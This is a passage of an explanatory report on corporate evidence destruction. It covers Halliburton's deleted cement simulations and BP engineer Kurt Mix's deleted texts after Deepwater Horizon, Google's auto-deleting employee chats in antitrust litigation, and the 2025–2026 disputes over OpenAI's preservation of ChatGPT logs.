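Prosecutors brought charges over deleted records at Halliburton and BP. A manager at Halliburton, which had pumped the cement meant to seal the well, had staff delete computer simulations of the cement job. Kurt Mix, a BP engineer, deleted text messages, some of them about how fast the oil was escaping. A jury convicted Mix of obstruction, but the verdict was overturned. Mix and Halliburton each eventually pleaded guilty to the same misdemeanour, damaging a computer without authorisation.

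### Six centralizers or twenty-one

A drilling crew lines a well with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Metal devices called centralizers, fitted to the outside of the casing, hold it away from the sides of the hole. If the pipe rests against one side, the cement tends to flow up the other side and can leave a channel through which oil and gas escape.

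Before the blowout, Halliburton recommended 21 centralizers because a program called OptiCem predicted channels in the cement with fewer. BP used six. Its managers thought the 15 extra centralizers were a type that could fall off and jam the casing as it was lowered, according to the civil trial findings of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2014). "But, who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine," a BP engineer wrote four days before the blowout.

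Two federal departments announced investigations on 27 April, and the agencies involved required Halliburton to preserve its material on the well. In early May the company set up a working group to study, among other things, whether the number of centralizers had contributed to the disaster. Around 14 May Anthony Badalamenti, its cementing technology director, told a program manager to simulate the cement job twice, once with six centralizers and once with 21. The program manager used Displace 3D, a newer program, still in development, that modelled how fluids move and meet inside a well. People who saw the results said the number of centralizers appeared to make little difference, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destruction of Evidence*.

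The following account comes mainly from the United States and Halliburton Energy Services' *Joint Memorandum in Support of Halliburton Energy Services, Inc.'s Guilty Plea* (2013), in which prosecutors and the company defended their settlement to the judge. Badalamenti told the program manager to delete the results, although a Halliburton executive had already instructed Badalamenti and others to preserve everything about the well. The program manager felt uncomfortable but deleted the files from his laptop and then from the recycle bin. He later told a colleague, "I did what I was told."

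Badalamenti also asked that colleague, who knew the software better, to repeat the simulations with the same inputs. The colleague reached the same conclusion. Badalamenti told him to "get rid of" the files, and the colleague kept them for a while, then deleted them too.

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who had deleted files partly to protect themselves, the two Halliburton employees seem to have acted only because a senior manager told them to. Halliburton had issued hold notices, but a notice is little help to an employee whose boss is in the room ordering the deletion.

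### Why anyone would delete this result

The result could look helpful to Halliburton, which had pumped the cement with six centralizers even though its own software predicted channels. A finding that six would work about as well as 21 would make that decision easier to defend.

But Halliburton was telling investigators that it had warned BP to use more centralizers. Brady (2013) reported for NPR that the company ran the simulations to strengthen that argument, but they weakened it. If the extra centralizers would have made no difference, BP's refusal to use them had not caused the blowout, and investigators would look harder at other causes, including Halliburton's cement. The result also cast doubt on Halliburton's OptiCem advice to BP.

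Badalamenti's plea establishes that he ordered both deletions on purpose, but not why. He may have distrusted the first results, since Displace 3D was unfinished and the program manager was less experienced with it. That explanation is harder to believe because he then had a more experienced colleague repeat the simulations, which is a sensible way to check a doubtful result, and had those results deleted too.

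Keeping the files would probably have harmed Halliburton less than he feared. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, who was hearing the civil case, found that using only six centralizers had not caused the cement to fail. Barbier accepted a theory from Halliburton's own expert, Gene Beck, that did not depend on the centralizers. Beck argued that a pressure surge had broken the casing near the bottom and that most of the cement had flowed out through the break.

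Barbier still held Halliburton's advice against BP, reasoning that BP knew of the predicted channelling and should therefore have run a cement bond log, an acoustic test that would have revealed the misplaced cement. BP had skipped the test and sent back to shore the crew who could have run it. This part of the ruling depended on what Halliburton had told BP before the blowout, so a simulation run in May could not affect it.

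### The search for the files and the guilty plea

BP learned of the missing model through the civil litigation. In December 2011 it asked for sanctions against Halliburton and for an independent firm to examine the computer, according to gCaptain's *BP: Halliburton Destroyed Oil-Spill Evidence*. BP also accused Halliburton staff of throwing away the results of tests on the cement itself. Halliburton's chief cement mixer for the Gulf had testified that the mixture seemed "thin" but that he had not put this in writing for his bosses because he feared someone would misinterpret it. Halliburton called the tests "random, informal post-incident testing".

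In January 2012 a judge refused to penalise Halliburton because BP had not shown that losing the simulations had harmed its case, but ordered Halliburton to give the computer to outside experts, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Denies BP Request to Penalize Halliburton* (2012). The experts could not recover the original simulations. After the first phase of the civil trial, a federal judge sanctioned Halliburton for destroying evidence, according to Law360's *Halliburton Sanctioned For Destroying Deepwater Evidence*.

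Halliburton pleaded guilty in September 2013. It paid a $200,000 fine, the maximum for the offence, accepted three years' probation, and agreed to keep cooperating with prosecutors. It had also given $55 million to a wildlife foundation working on the Gulf, a donation the government said was not part of the deal, according to POGO's *Halliburton Pleads Guilty to Destroying Evidence*.

Halliburton pleaded guilty to damaging computers without authorisation, even though the computers were its own. The plea required an odd combination of admissions. Halliburton had to admit that Badalamenti acted without its permission, since otherwise there was no crime, but also that he acted within the scope of his job, since otherwise the company was not guilty of it.

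Section 1519 seems to fit the facts better, because federal investigations were already under way, but prosecutors would have had to prove that Badalamenti meant to impede them. The computer offence requires only that the damage was intentional and unauthorised, so both sides could settle the case without agreeing on why he did it.

Public Citizen's *Three reasons the court should reject Halliburton's plea agreement* objected that a misdemeanour was too light a charge for destroying evidence about a disaster that killed 11 people. It also doubted the praise for Halliburton's cooperation and asked why senior executives had taken more than three years to learn of the deletions. That overstates the delay, since BP was complaining in court about the missing model within about 18 months. Public Citizen asked a better question when it raised whether the people running the internal inquiry had ever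 asked what happened to the simulations. If they were waiting for a report on centralizers, they should have noticed that it never came.

The judge, Jane Triche Milazzo, gave Halliburton credit for reporting the deletions itself and for trying hard to recover the files. The company had also extended its litigation holds to cover material created after a hold began, which would include simulations like these. It had moved some data collection from the IT department to its lawyers and hired staff to oversee preservation.

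Badalamenti pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2013. He received a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $1,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Halliburton Manager Gets Probation In Gulf Spill*.

### Kurt Mix and the flow rate

After the blowout, Mix estimated how much oil was leaving the well. The public estimate was 1,000 barrels a day at first, and the Coast Guard later raised it to 5,000. Mix's early models gave figures close to or above 100,000, according to Judge Edith Brown Clement's 2015 appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Kurt Mix*.

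BP's plan for stopping the leak, called Top Kill, depended on this number. BP would pump heavy mud into the well faster than the oil came out. At a meeting on 17 May that Mix attended, scientists said it would not work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. BP tried it anyway from 26 to 28 May and failed. On the first evening Mix texted his supervisor and close friend, John Sprague: "Too much flowrate – over 15,000."

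BP had sent Mix several hold notices, which specifically covered text messages. In early October 2010 he deleted his whole conversation with Sprague, about 331 messages. Prosecutors said he had just learned that a firm working for BP's lawyers was going to collect his files. In August 2011, when a firm was about to copy his phone, he allegedly deleted more than 100 messages with a contractor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former BP Engineer Arrested for Obstruction of Justice*. Prosecutors charged him in 2012 with two counts of obstruction, one for each conversation. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison.

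The government argued that Mix had kept his high estimates from the scientists at the May meeting and later wanted to hide what he had really thought. Sprague was one of the few people he had been candid with. Mix replied that he had only meant to delete a photograph of himself smiling in a pink shirt, which Sprague had taken and texted to him, and had deleted the whole conversation without thinking.

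Some evidence supported Mix. He had taken his phone, with the messages still on it, to a meeting with the data collection firm on 27 September, a week before the deletion. The defence presented evidence that his laptop held all the important information from the texts. The defence also had evidence, which the government disputed, that his team had disclosed a worst case of 87,000 barrels a day at the May meeting.

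Investigators recovered all but about 17 of the messages with Sprague, and some of the recovered messages also helped the defence. Clement thought they suggested that Mix hoped, and sometimes believed, that Top Kill would succeed. He would have had little reason for hope if he had known the flow was far too high. The text about 15,000 barrels suggests that he did know, but he wrote it after pumping had begun, so it is weak evidence of what he knew at the meeting nine days earlier.

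### A verdict and a remark in a lift

In December 2013 jurors convicted Mix over the messages to Sprague and acquitted him on the other count. While they were deadlocked, the forewoman had told the others that she had overheard something in the courthouse lift that made her more comfortable voting guilty. She had heard a man say that other BP employees were facing prosecution too, but the other jurors stopped her before she could tell them this.

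Judge Stanwood Duval ordered a new trial in June 2014 because of the forewoman's remark, but rejected Mix's argument that the evidence was too weak to convict, Insurance Journal reported. The appeals court agreed in June 2015 that the remark had probably influenced the jury. Clement added that the case was not one-sided, and that jurors who believed Mix's evidence would probably not have found that he acted "corruptly".

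The second trial was due to start on 30 November 2015, according to Energy Voice. On 6 November prosecutors dropped the obstruction charge, and Mix pleaded guilty to the computer misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to six months' probation and 60 hours of community service. Mix admitted deleting a conversation with a friend without BP's permission. His lawyers described the friend as a co-worker and the texts as mostly personal, according to Bangor Daily News' *Ex-BP engineer cleared of obstruction in Gulf of Mexico spill* (2015). But Biz New Orleans' *Ex-BP Engineer Pleads Guilty In Gulf Oil Spill Probe* reported that he had exchanged the texts with a contractor, so it is unclear whether the plea covered the messages to Sprague.

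### The penalties and the money at stake

| Defendant | Penalty | What the deleted evidence concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Halliburton | $200,000 fine and three years' probation | Whether BP's choice of six centralizers caused the blowout, and so how the companies should share the cost |
| Anthony Badalamenti | $1,000 fine, one year's probation, 100 hours of community service | The same |
| Kurt Mix | Six months' probation, 60 hours of community service | How much oil was escaping, and what BP staff believed about it |

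Halliburton's fine equaled just under four minutes of its revenue, according to a newspaper calculation that Public Citizen cited. Far more money was at stake in the civil case. Each company's liability would depend on its share of the fault, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Halliburton spill probe resolved. Will BP contractor cut another deal?* explained at the time of the plea. Barbier put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% on Halliburton, according to BakerHostetler's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. Two days before that ruling, Halliburton announced a settlement of about $1.1 billion with most of the people and businesses suing it.

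BP's fines under the Clean Water Act started at $1,100 a barrel, as the Society of Environmental Journalists noted when the FBI arrested Mix. A flow of 15,000 barrels a day, the figure in his text, would therefore have meant at least $11 million more in fines for each day the well flowed than the public estimate of 5,000.

These sums measure what was in dispute, and the deleted files could have affected only a small part of it. Barbier reached his finding on centralizers without the original simulations. A separate part of the civil trial dealt with how much oil had escaped, and Mix's text was a quick judgment, not a measurement. The text mattered more to the criminal investigation, because the FBI was examining whether BP had deliberately understated the flow, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First BP oil spill arrest*. In 2015, a jury acquitted David Rainey, the BP executive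 accused of manipulating the estimates.

Still, people decide whether to delete a file before they know how much it will matter, and a maximum fine of $200,000 is a weak deterrent when a company may owe billions. Volkswagen's deletions had a much larger effect on its sentence because it was also convicted of an enormous fraud, and the deletions increased the fine for that fraud under the sentencing guidelines, whereas Halliburton had no other conviction.

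Public Citizen quoted Robert Weisberg, a Stanford law professor, who saw the plea as an incentive for companies to confess and "cooperate like crazy" in return for a misdemeanour. That exchange is reasonable if prosecutors would otherwise never hear of the deletions, but less attractive in a case like this one, where an opponent in a lawsuit was already asking for the files.

### What a second run could not restore

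Unlike most records that companies destroy, the Halliburton files contained a calculation that someone could repeat. A consulting company did this under a court order, using the inputs that the second employee certified he believed he had used in 2010. He confirmed that the output matched what he remembered seeing.

The new version therefore relied on one man's memory, both for the model's inputs and for judging whether the result looked right. He had not run the first pair of simulations himself. In a footnote, the United States and Halliburton Energy Services stated that the government took no position on whether the employees had interpreted the results correctly or whether the models represented the actual cement job.

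The deletions hardly mattered for the engineering question, because anyone with the well data could study the effect of centralizers, using better software if they had it. But investigators also needed to know what Halliburton's managers had seen by the middle of May 2010, while the company was pointing to its advice about centralizers. A new simulation could not show how small the "little difference" had looked on the laptop or who had been in the room. That evidence came from the two employees. If both had kept quiet, a later run could have given the same answer without revealing that Halliburton had already obtained it twice. Similarly, repeating a safety test on an AI model would not show what its developer knew before release.

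People who rerun the simulations later can also choose their inputs with the dispute in mind. The original files would have shown which assumptions Halliburton's staff made less than a month after the blowout, before anyone had to defend those assumptions in court.

Mix's deletion left nearly the opposite gap in the evidence. His flow-rate work survived on his laptop, and other experts could estimate the flow independently. His text of 26 May was valuable because it recorded what he told his boss on the first night of Top Kill, and investigators had that record only because they recovered the message itself. They never recovered about 17 other texts, and they could not reconstruct them from the models on his laptop.

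## Google: chats set to delete themselves

For years Google deleted many of its employees' internal chat messages after 24 hours, and the deletions continued for staff whose records it had a legal duty to preserve. Three federal judges criticised this in antitrust cases between 2023 and 2025. One found that Google had meant to keep the messages out of court, and he let a jury assume the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google. The other two ruled against Google on other evidence and did not sanction it for the deletions. Prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone.

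### How the deletion worked

Every conversation on Google Chat, the company's messaging app, had a history setting. With history on, Google kept messages for between 30 days and 18 months, and longer for an employee under a litigation hold. With history off, Google deleted them after 24 hours, even if the employee was under a hold. One-to-one conversations began with history off, so an employee who wanted to keep one had to turn history on.

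The default dates from 2008. Slides in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*, from the later trial over Google's search business, reproduce a message about it from Kent Walker, now Google's chief legal officer. Walker reminded staff that Google was involved in several significant legal and regulatory matters. He warned that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery," the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

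Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over the rules of its Play Store for Android apps. Google placed 383 employees under a litigation hold. It could have turned on chat history for all of them, but it left each employee to decide which chats were relevant and save them. In October 2020 it assured the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve evidence, without mentioning the chats.

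Margaret Lam, who worked on Google's revenue-sharing deals with phone makers, was one of the people making these decisions. She testified that she had "no idea" what was relevant, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Google’s Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024). The order also quotes chats in which she asked to turn history off, once because of "legal sensitivity" and once so that there would be no "trail of us talking about waivers, etc." She explained the absence of one document by writing that "competition legal might not want us to have a doc like that at all", followed by a smiley.

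Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, once asked in a group chat, "can we change the setting of this group to history off". In *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, a critical collection of the court filings, the economist Benjamin Edelman (2025) reports that Pichai testified he knew chats with history off disappeared after a day, even when a legal hold required Google to keep them.

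The Justice Department had sued Google over search in October 2020. Its *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) states that the daily deletion continued until 8 February 2023, two days before the memorandum's date. Google later handed over nearly 20,000 chats, some from backup files, according to *The United States’ Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (Department of Justice, 2023). Nobody knows how many relevant messages were lost.

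### Copying lawyers to make messages look privileged

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential messages in which its staff ask for or receive legal advice. Copying a lawyer on a business email does not make it privileged. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) accused Google of teaching employees to act as though it did, through a training course called "Communicate with Care".

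The same course recommended chat for sensitive subjects. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* (Edelman, 2025) reports that government lawyers in the advertising technology case quoted the course as advising that "off the record" chats were better than email because Google did not retain the chats. The lawyers also said the course gave detailed instructions for writing an email that would appear privileged.

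Emily Garber, a Google lawyer, testified in the Epic trial that employees would "loop in" a lawyer because they believed this made an email more likely to count as privileged. Garber called it "fake privilege" and attributed it to a misunderstanding of the rules. But Pichai testified that he had sometimes marked emails privileged only to show that they were confidential, and Judge James Donato, who presided, wrote that Pichai knew this was a misuse.

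A false privilege label does less permanent damage than deletion because the email still exists and a judge can order the company to produce it. But the other side has to notice and challenge the label, often without seeing the email's text. Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, declined in 2022 to sanction Google over the practice.

### Three rulings on the same practice

| Case | Judge and date | Finding on intent | Sanction for the lost chats |
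|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Google (California) | James Donato, March 2023 | Google meant to deprive its opponents of the chats | Opponents' legal costs on the issue, then an instruction allowing jurors to draw an adverse inference |
| Search (Washington, DC) | Amit Mehta, August 2024 | None | None |
| Advertising technology (Virginia) | Leonie Brinkema, April 2025 | None, though she thought the conduct might deserve a sanction | None |

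Donato held hearings on the chats in January 2023. That March he found that Google had "intended to subvert the discovery process". He based this finding on Google's decision to leave automatic deletion on, its failure to check what employees were saving, and its lack of candour with the court. He put off deciding what to tell the jury.

More evidence came out at the trial that November and December, including testimony from Lam, Garber and Pichai. Donato considered a mandatory instruction, which would have required jurors to assume that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. Before deciding, he heard from Walker without the jury present. Donato wrote afterwards that Walker "showed little awareness of the problems and had not investigated them", and that much of the testimony contradicted facts already established.

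Donato still chose the milder, permissive instruction, which let jurors decide whether to draw the inference. Both sides had been able to argue about the chats to the jury. He also barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020, when the lawsuit began. The jury unanimously found for Epic but gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the missing chats influenced the verdict. Epic also had plenty of surviving documents, including internal ones about keeping rival app stores off phones.

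Google appealed, but in July 2025 the appeals court upheld the verdict and the order to open up the Play Store. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Judge Margaret McKeown (2025) addressed the definition of the market, the use of a jury, two other jury instructions and the scope of the order, so the court did not decide whether Donato had been right about the chats.

Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government had asked him to presume that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google, but he thought this would not change his view of its liability. He was still "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He wrote that a company that relies on its employees to identify and save evidence does so at its own peril, and that Google "may not be so lucky in the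 next one".

The next ruling was similar. MLex's *Google's evidence destruction, privilege abuse a 'serious problem'* reports that before the advertising trial, Brinkema told Google that its "clear abuse of privilege" and destruction of evidence were a "very serious problem". In April 2025 she wrote that its "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" on spoliation and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* explains that sanctions were unnecessary because she could rule for the government on the available evidence.

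That reason applies only to the claims the government won. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) notes that Brinkema dismissed a third claim, about networks that serve advertisers, and that her decision not to sanction Google applied only "at this juncture". An adverse inference probably would not have saved the third claim, because the government had not established that those networks formed a separate market.

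A judge can reasonably decline to impose a sanction when the injured party has won anyway, because the civil rule exists mainly to repair the harm to that party's case. But this does little to deter deletion. A company that deletes its chats faces no extra penalty if the surviving evidence is enough to defeat it, and it may win if the evidence isn't enough. Mehta remarked that the search case lacked the blunt internal messages seen in earlier monopoly cases.

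Neither government case is known to have led to a later sanction over the chats. Brinkema ordered changes to Google's advertising business on 2 September 2026 but did not break it up, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The Department of Justice (2026) announced that the changes include closer integration between Google's products and those of its rivals. The department has not ruled out appealing her refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Mehta had also refused to order a breakup in the search case, which has gone to an appeals court. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found Google had broken the law but let it keep its main competitive weapons. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute,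 filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

Other opponents have sought further sanctions, including a group of states led by Texas in their own advertising case (*Plaintiff States' Motion for Spoliation Sanctions*, 2025). That May, plaintiffs in New York requested an adverse inference and cited all three judges, according to Edelman in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*.

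### Google's defence

Google argued that the law does not require a company to record every conversation. Employees talk in corridors and by phone, and nobody expects a transcript. Many of their chat messages, such as lunch plans or questions about a meeting, are just as casual and have no value as evidence.

Google also said it had taken reasonable steps, which is all that the civil rule on lost electronic evidence requires. Its lawyers wrote that the rule "does not call for perfection", in a filing quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. They said the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice and had not explained why chats would contain anything missing from the "massive corpus" of contracts, emails, presentations and strategy documents that Google had produced. In the search case, Google also relied on its hold notices, which had given employees explicit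 instructions about chats. It told Donato that it had not improperly withheld any document as privileged and that Epic's questions had given jurors the opposite impression.

A chat is a written record from the moment someone sends it, so Google only had to stop deleting these messages to preserve them. Google is right that it had no duty to record conversations, but a telephone call, unlike a chat, usually leaves no record that a company could lose.

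Donato rejected the claim that chats were too trivial to matter, finding that employees had used them for relevant and substantive business. Google's training had advised staff to take sensitive subjects off email. If they did, the chats were more likely than the emails to contain what an opponent would want. Casual messages can also be revealing, as Boeing found with its pilots' chat.

Mehta ruled in June 2023 that Google had waived privilege over the hold notices by using them in its defence, which put their contents at issue, according to Sidley. Donato objected that Google had let each recipient decide whether to save chats and never monitored what they did. Lam's testimony shows that an instruction to save relevant chats achieves little when the employee cannot tell which ones are relevant.

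Google's strongest defence is its argument about prejudice. The government won most of both cases without the chats, which gives some support to Google's claim that the other documents were enough. But an opponent can rarely show what a deleted message contained, so strictly requiring such proof would favour parties that delete thoroughly. The civil rule therefore allows an adverse inference without separate proof of prejudice once a judge finds intent.

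### The agencies' statement of January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division announced that the letters and legal demands they send to companies would now explicitly mention collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging, meaning chat that deletes itself after a set time. Henry Liu, who ran the FTC's competition bureau, said the duty to preserve "applies to new methods of collaboration and information sharing tools", according to Covington (2024).

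The documents affected include preservation letters, grand jury subpoenas and "second requests", which are the agencies' demands for more information during a merger review (JD Supra). BakerHostetler (2024) reported that Manish Kumar of the Antitrust Division warned that failure to produce ephemeral messages "may result in obstruction of justice charges". McDermott's *FTC and DOJ* interpreted Kumar as calling ephemeral messaging platforms in general "designed to hide evidence", but his sentence could also refer only to apps built for that purpose.

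The agencies described the obligation as longstanding, and their statement created no new duty. It mainly affects proof. Once a company has received a letter that names its chat apps, it can hardly claim it thought the hold covered only email, and an employee who lets the messages disappear will find it harder to claim ignorance. This applies to any company the agencies investigate, including AI developers.

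Neither agency is known to have withdrawn the statement as of early December 2026, although the officials it quotes served under the previous administration. In November 2024 the Antitrust Division also added questions about ephemeral messaging to its guidance on judging a company's compliance programme. If the agencies dropped the new wording, companies would still have to preserve relevant chats under the older rules.

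### Why nobody faced obstruction charges

A judge in a civil case can penalise a party, but charging it with obstruction is up to prosecutors. Only Donato found that Google had acted with intent, and his case was between two private companies. The judges in the government's cases never ruled on intent. Even Donato's finding would not meet the criminal standard of proof.

The statutes could apply to conduct like this, because a federal lawsuit counts as an official proceeding under section 1512(c)(1) and section 1505 prohibits obstructing the Justice Department's civil antitrust demands.

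It would be harder to find a person who acted corruptly. Google adopted the default in 2008, long before these lawsuits, and its lawyers later sent notices telling staff to preserve evidence. The timer also deleted chats regardless of their content, whereas Volkswagen's engineers chose which files to delete. A court would also have to decide whether leaving a timer running counts as destroying a record.

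Employees who turned history off for a particular conversation would be easier to prosecute, since they made a choice about a specific subject. Lam's wish to avoid a "trail" is the kind of remark prosecutors look for, but under section 1512 they would still have to connect it to a proceeding she had in mind. Her lawyers could say that she was following habits Google had taught her. Prosecutors would also have a hard time justifying to a jury why they charged a junior employee for those habits and not the executives who set the policy.

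Prosecutors have not publicly explained their decision not to charge Google. A conviction might have hurt the company less than the civil cases did. To justify a fine above the usual $500,000 limit, prosecutors would have had to put a value on messages nobody could read, which would have been difficult. In the Epic case, jurors were allowed to assume that the missing messages were unfavorable to Google, and their verdict forced the company to change how it runs its app store.

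## AI companies: preservation demands and evidence disputes in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have been charged with obstruction over its AI work or sanctioned by a court for losing evidence about that work. Google also develops AI models, but its sanction in the Epic case concerned chats about an app store. Opponents in lawsuits have accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of destroying evidence, and OpenAI has accused a rival of the same. Judges have criticised OpenAI's conduct and ordered it to keep or hand over records, but they have not decided whether it destroyed evidence unlawfully.

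### The order to keep every ChatGPT conversation

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other news organisations brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations between users and the chatbot, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2024 the Times told OpenAI in writing that it had to preserve the logs.

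According to a motion by the news organisations suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the company keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The deleted conversations include those that users erased and those they had with history switched off. When the plaintiffs asked for a preservation order in January 2025, OpenAI said it had no technology for saving only the conversations that referred to their articles.

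On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. An ordinary litigation hold stops a company from deleting its own staff's records, but this order also stopped OpenAI from deleting conversations at its customers' request, even if they were about an illness or a divorce and had nothing to do with newspapers.

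Ten days later, OpenAI filed a brief arguing that forcing it to keep chats users wanted deleted was an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. If those users did delete their chats, the surviving logs would contain less copied journalism than the deleted ones, but Stein did not find that this had happened.

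OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in late September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought the demand and "restored our users' control over their private chats".

By then the plaintiffs had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, but OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. Wang ordered it to do so, and Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026, as Berg reported in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (2026). Stein reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, which made their privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

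### The July 2026 motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing that it could search them. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press).

The motion relies heavily on Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five sworn declarations and testified on the company's behalf. Wang ordered him to testify again because he had been poorly prepared the first time. According to the plaintiffs, his second session in April 2026 revealed that OpenAI had built a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say that by June 2023 the company had also collected 78 million conversations and removed personal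 details from them, and that it had tools to search such collections for the plaintiffs' articles.

| Issue | What the News Plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI has said | What the court has said or done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The May 2025 order | OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and went on deleting | The order violated users' privacy | In February 2026 Wang called "how and whether" OpenAI had complied "an ongoing issue" |
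| Search tools | OpenAI denied having tools that it was already using | Project Giraffe addressed "a different question", though a closely related one | Found that Monaco's first session had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" a fair examination |
| The 78 million conversations | OpenAI hid them for nearly two years | The plaintiffs could have inspected them since April 2025 | Ordered OpenAI to produce them |
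| Redactions in the 20 million sample | OpenAI used an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions | The redactions were "intentionally robust" | Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later |

The finding about Monaco's first session concerned how OpenAI's witness and lawyers behaved, not lost evidence. Wang had also held off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

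OpenAI replied in mid-August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued the motion mischaracterised events and treated routine discovery practices as misconduct. No ruling on the motion is known as of early December 2026. The authors suing OpenAI in the same proceedings plan a separate motion over its destruction of data related to books.

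OpenAI has similarly accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. Earlier, in November 2024, the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. OpenAI blames a change that the Times had requested, and says the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive.

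### Whether OpenAI misled the court about its tools

Monaco worded his declarations carefully. In May 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and that building one would take an engineer's full-time work and a lot of money. He was answering a request to search every log OpenAI still had, most of which were compressed and stored offline. A tool that worked on 78 million prepared conversations would not necessarily work on that archive.

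This reading is harder to accept for the declaration as a whole, because 78 million conversations are a large dataset by ordinary standards. Monaco also wrote that August that 20 million records was "far larger than any dataset I have previously scrubbed". That could be true of Monaco personally, but a judge would not have guessed from it that the company had already scrubbed nearly four times as many. Most of the testimony that supposedly contradicts these statements is redacted in the public filing, so outsiders have only the plaintiffs' description of it.

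Wang's order covered everybody's conversations partly because OpenAI said it could not pick out the relevant ones. If OpenAI could have identified the conversations that reproduced news articles, it could have offered to keep only those, and users would have had far less reason to object on privacy grounds.

### What the missing logs could have shown

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing "billions" of conversations, but compressing a file does not destroy it. Monaco estimated the cost of retrieving and decompressing the logs, and the civil rule on lost electronic evidence applies only to information that a party cannot restore or replace. The plaintiffs' stronger complaint is that OpenAI destroyed data, including nearly all the logs from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, and billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted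 or conducted with history off.

ChatGPT's users, not OpenAI's staff, chose which of these conversations to delete, mostly for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. That makes it harder to prove that OpenAI meant to deprive its opponents of evidence. But user choice is a weaker explanation for the deletion of API logs, and weaker still for anything deleted after Wang ordered the company to stop.

The plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They round the total up to 10% of the sample, although their figures add up to roughly 9%.

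The effect of those replacements depends on whether the missing conversations were typical. Suppose ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation in a thousand. A million conversations deleted at random would have included about 1,000 such cases, and replacing the million with other random conversations would hardly change the total. But if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were much more likely to delete their chats, the missing million could have held more copied articles than the rest of the sample. The plaintiffs also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news online.

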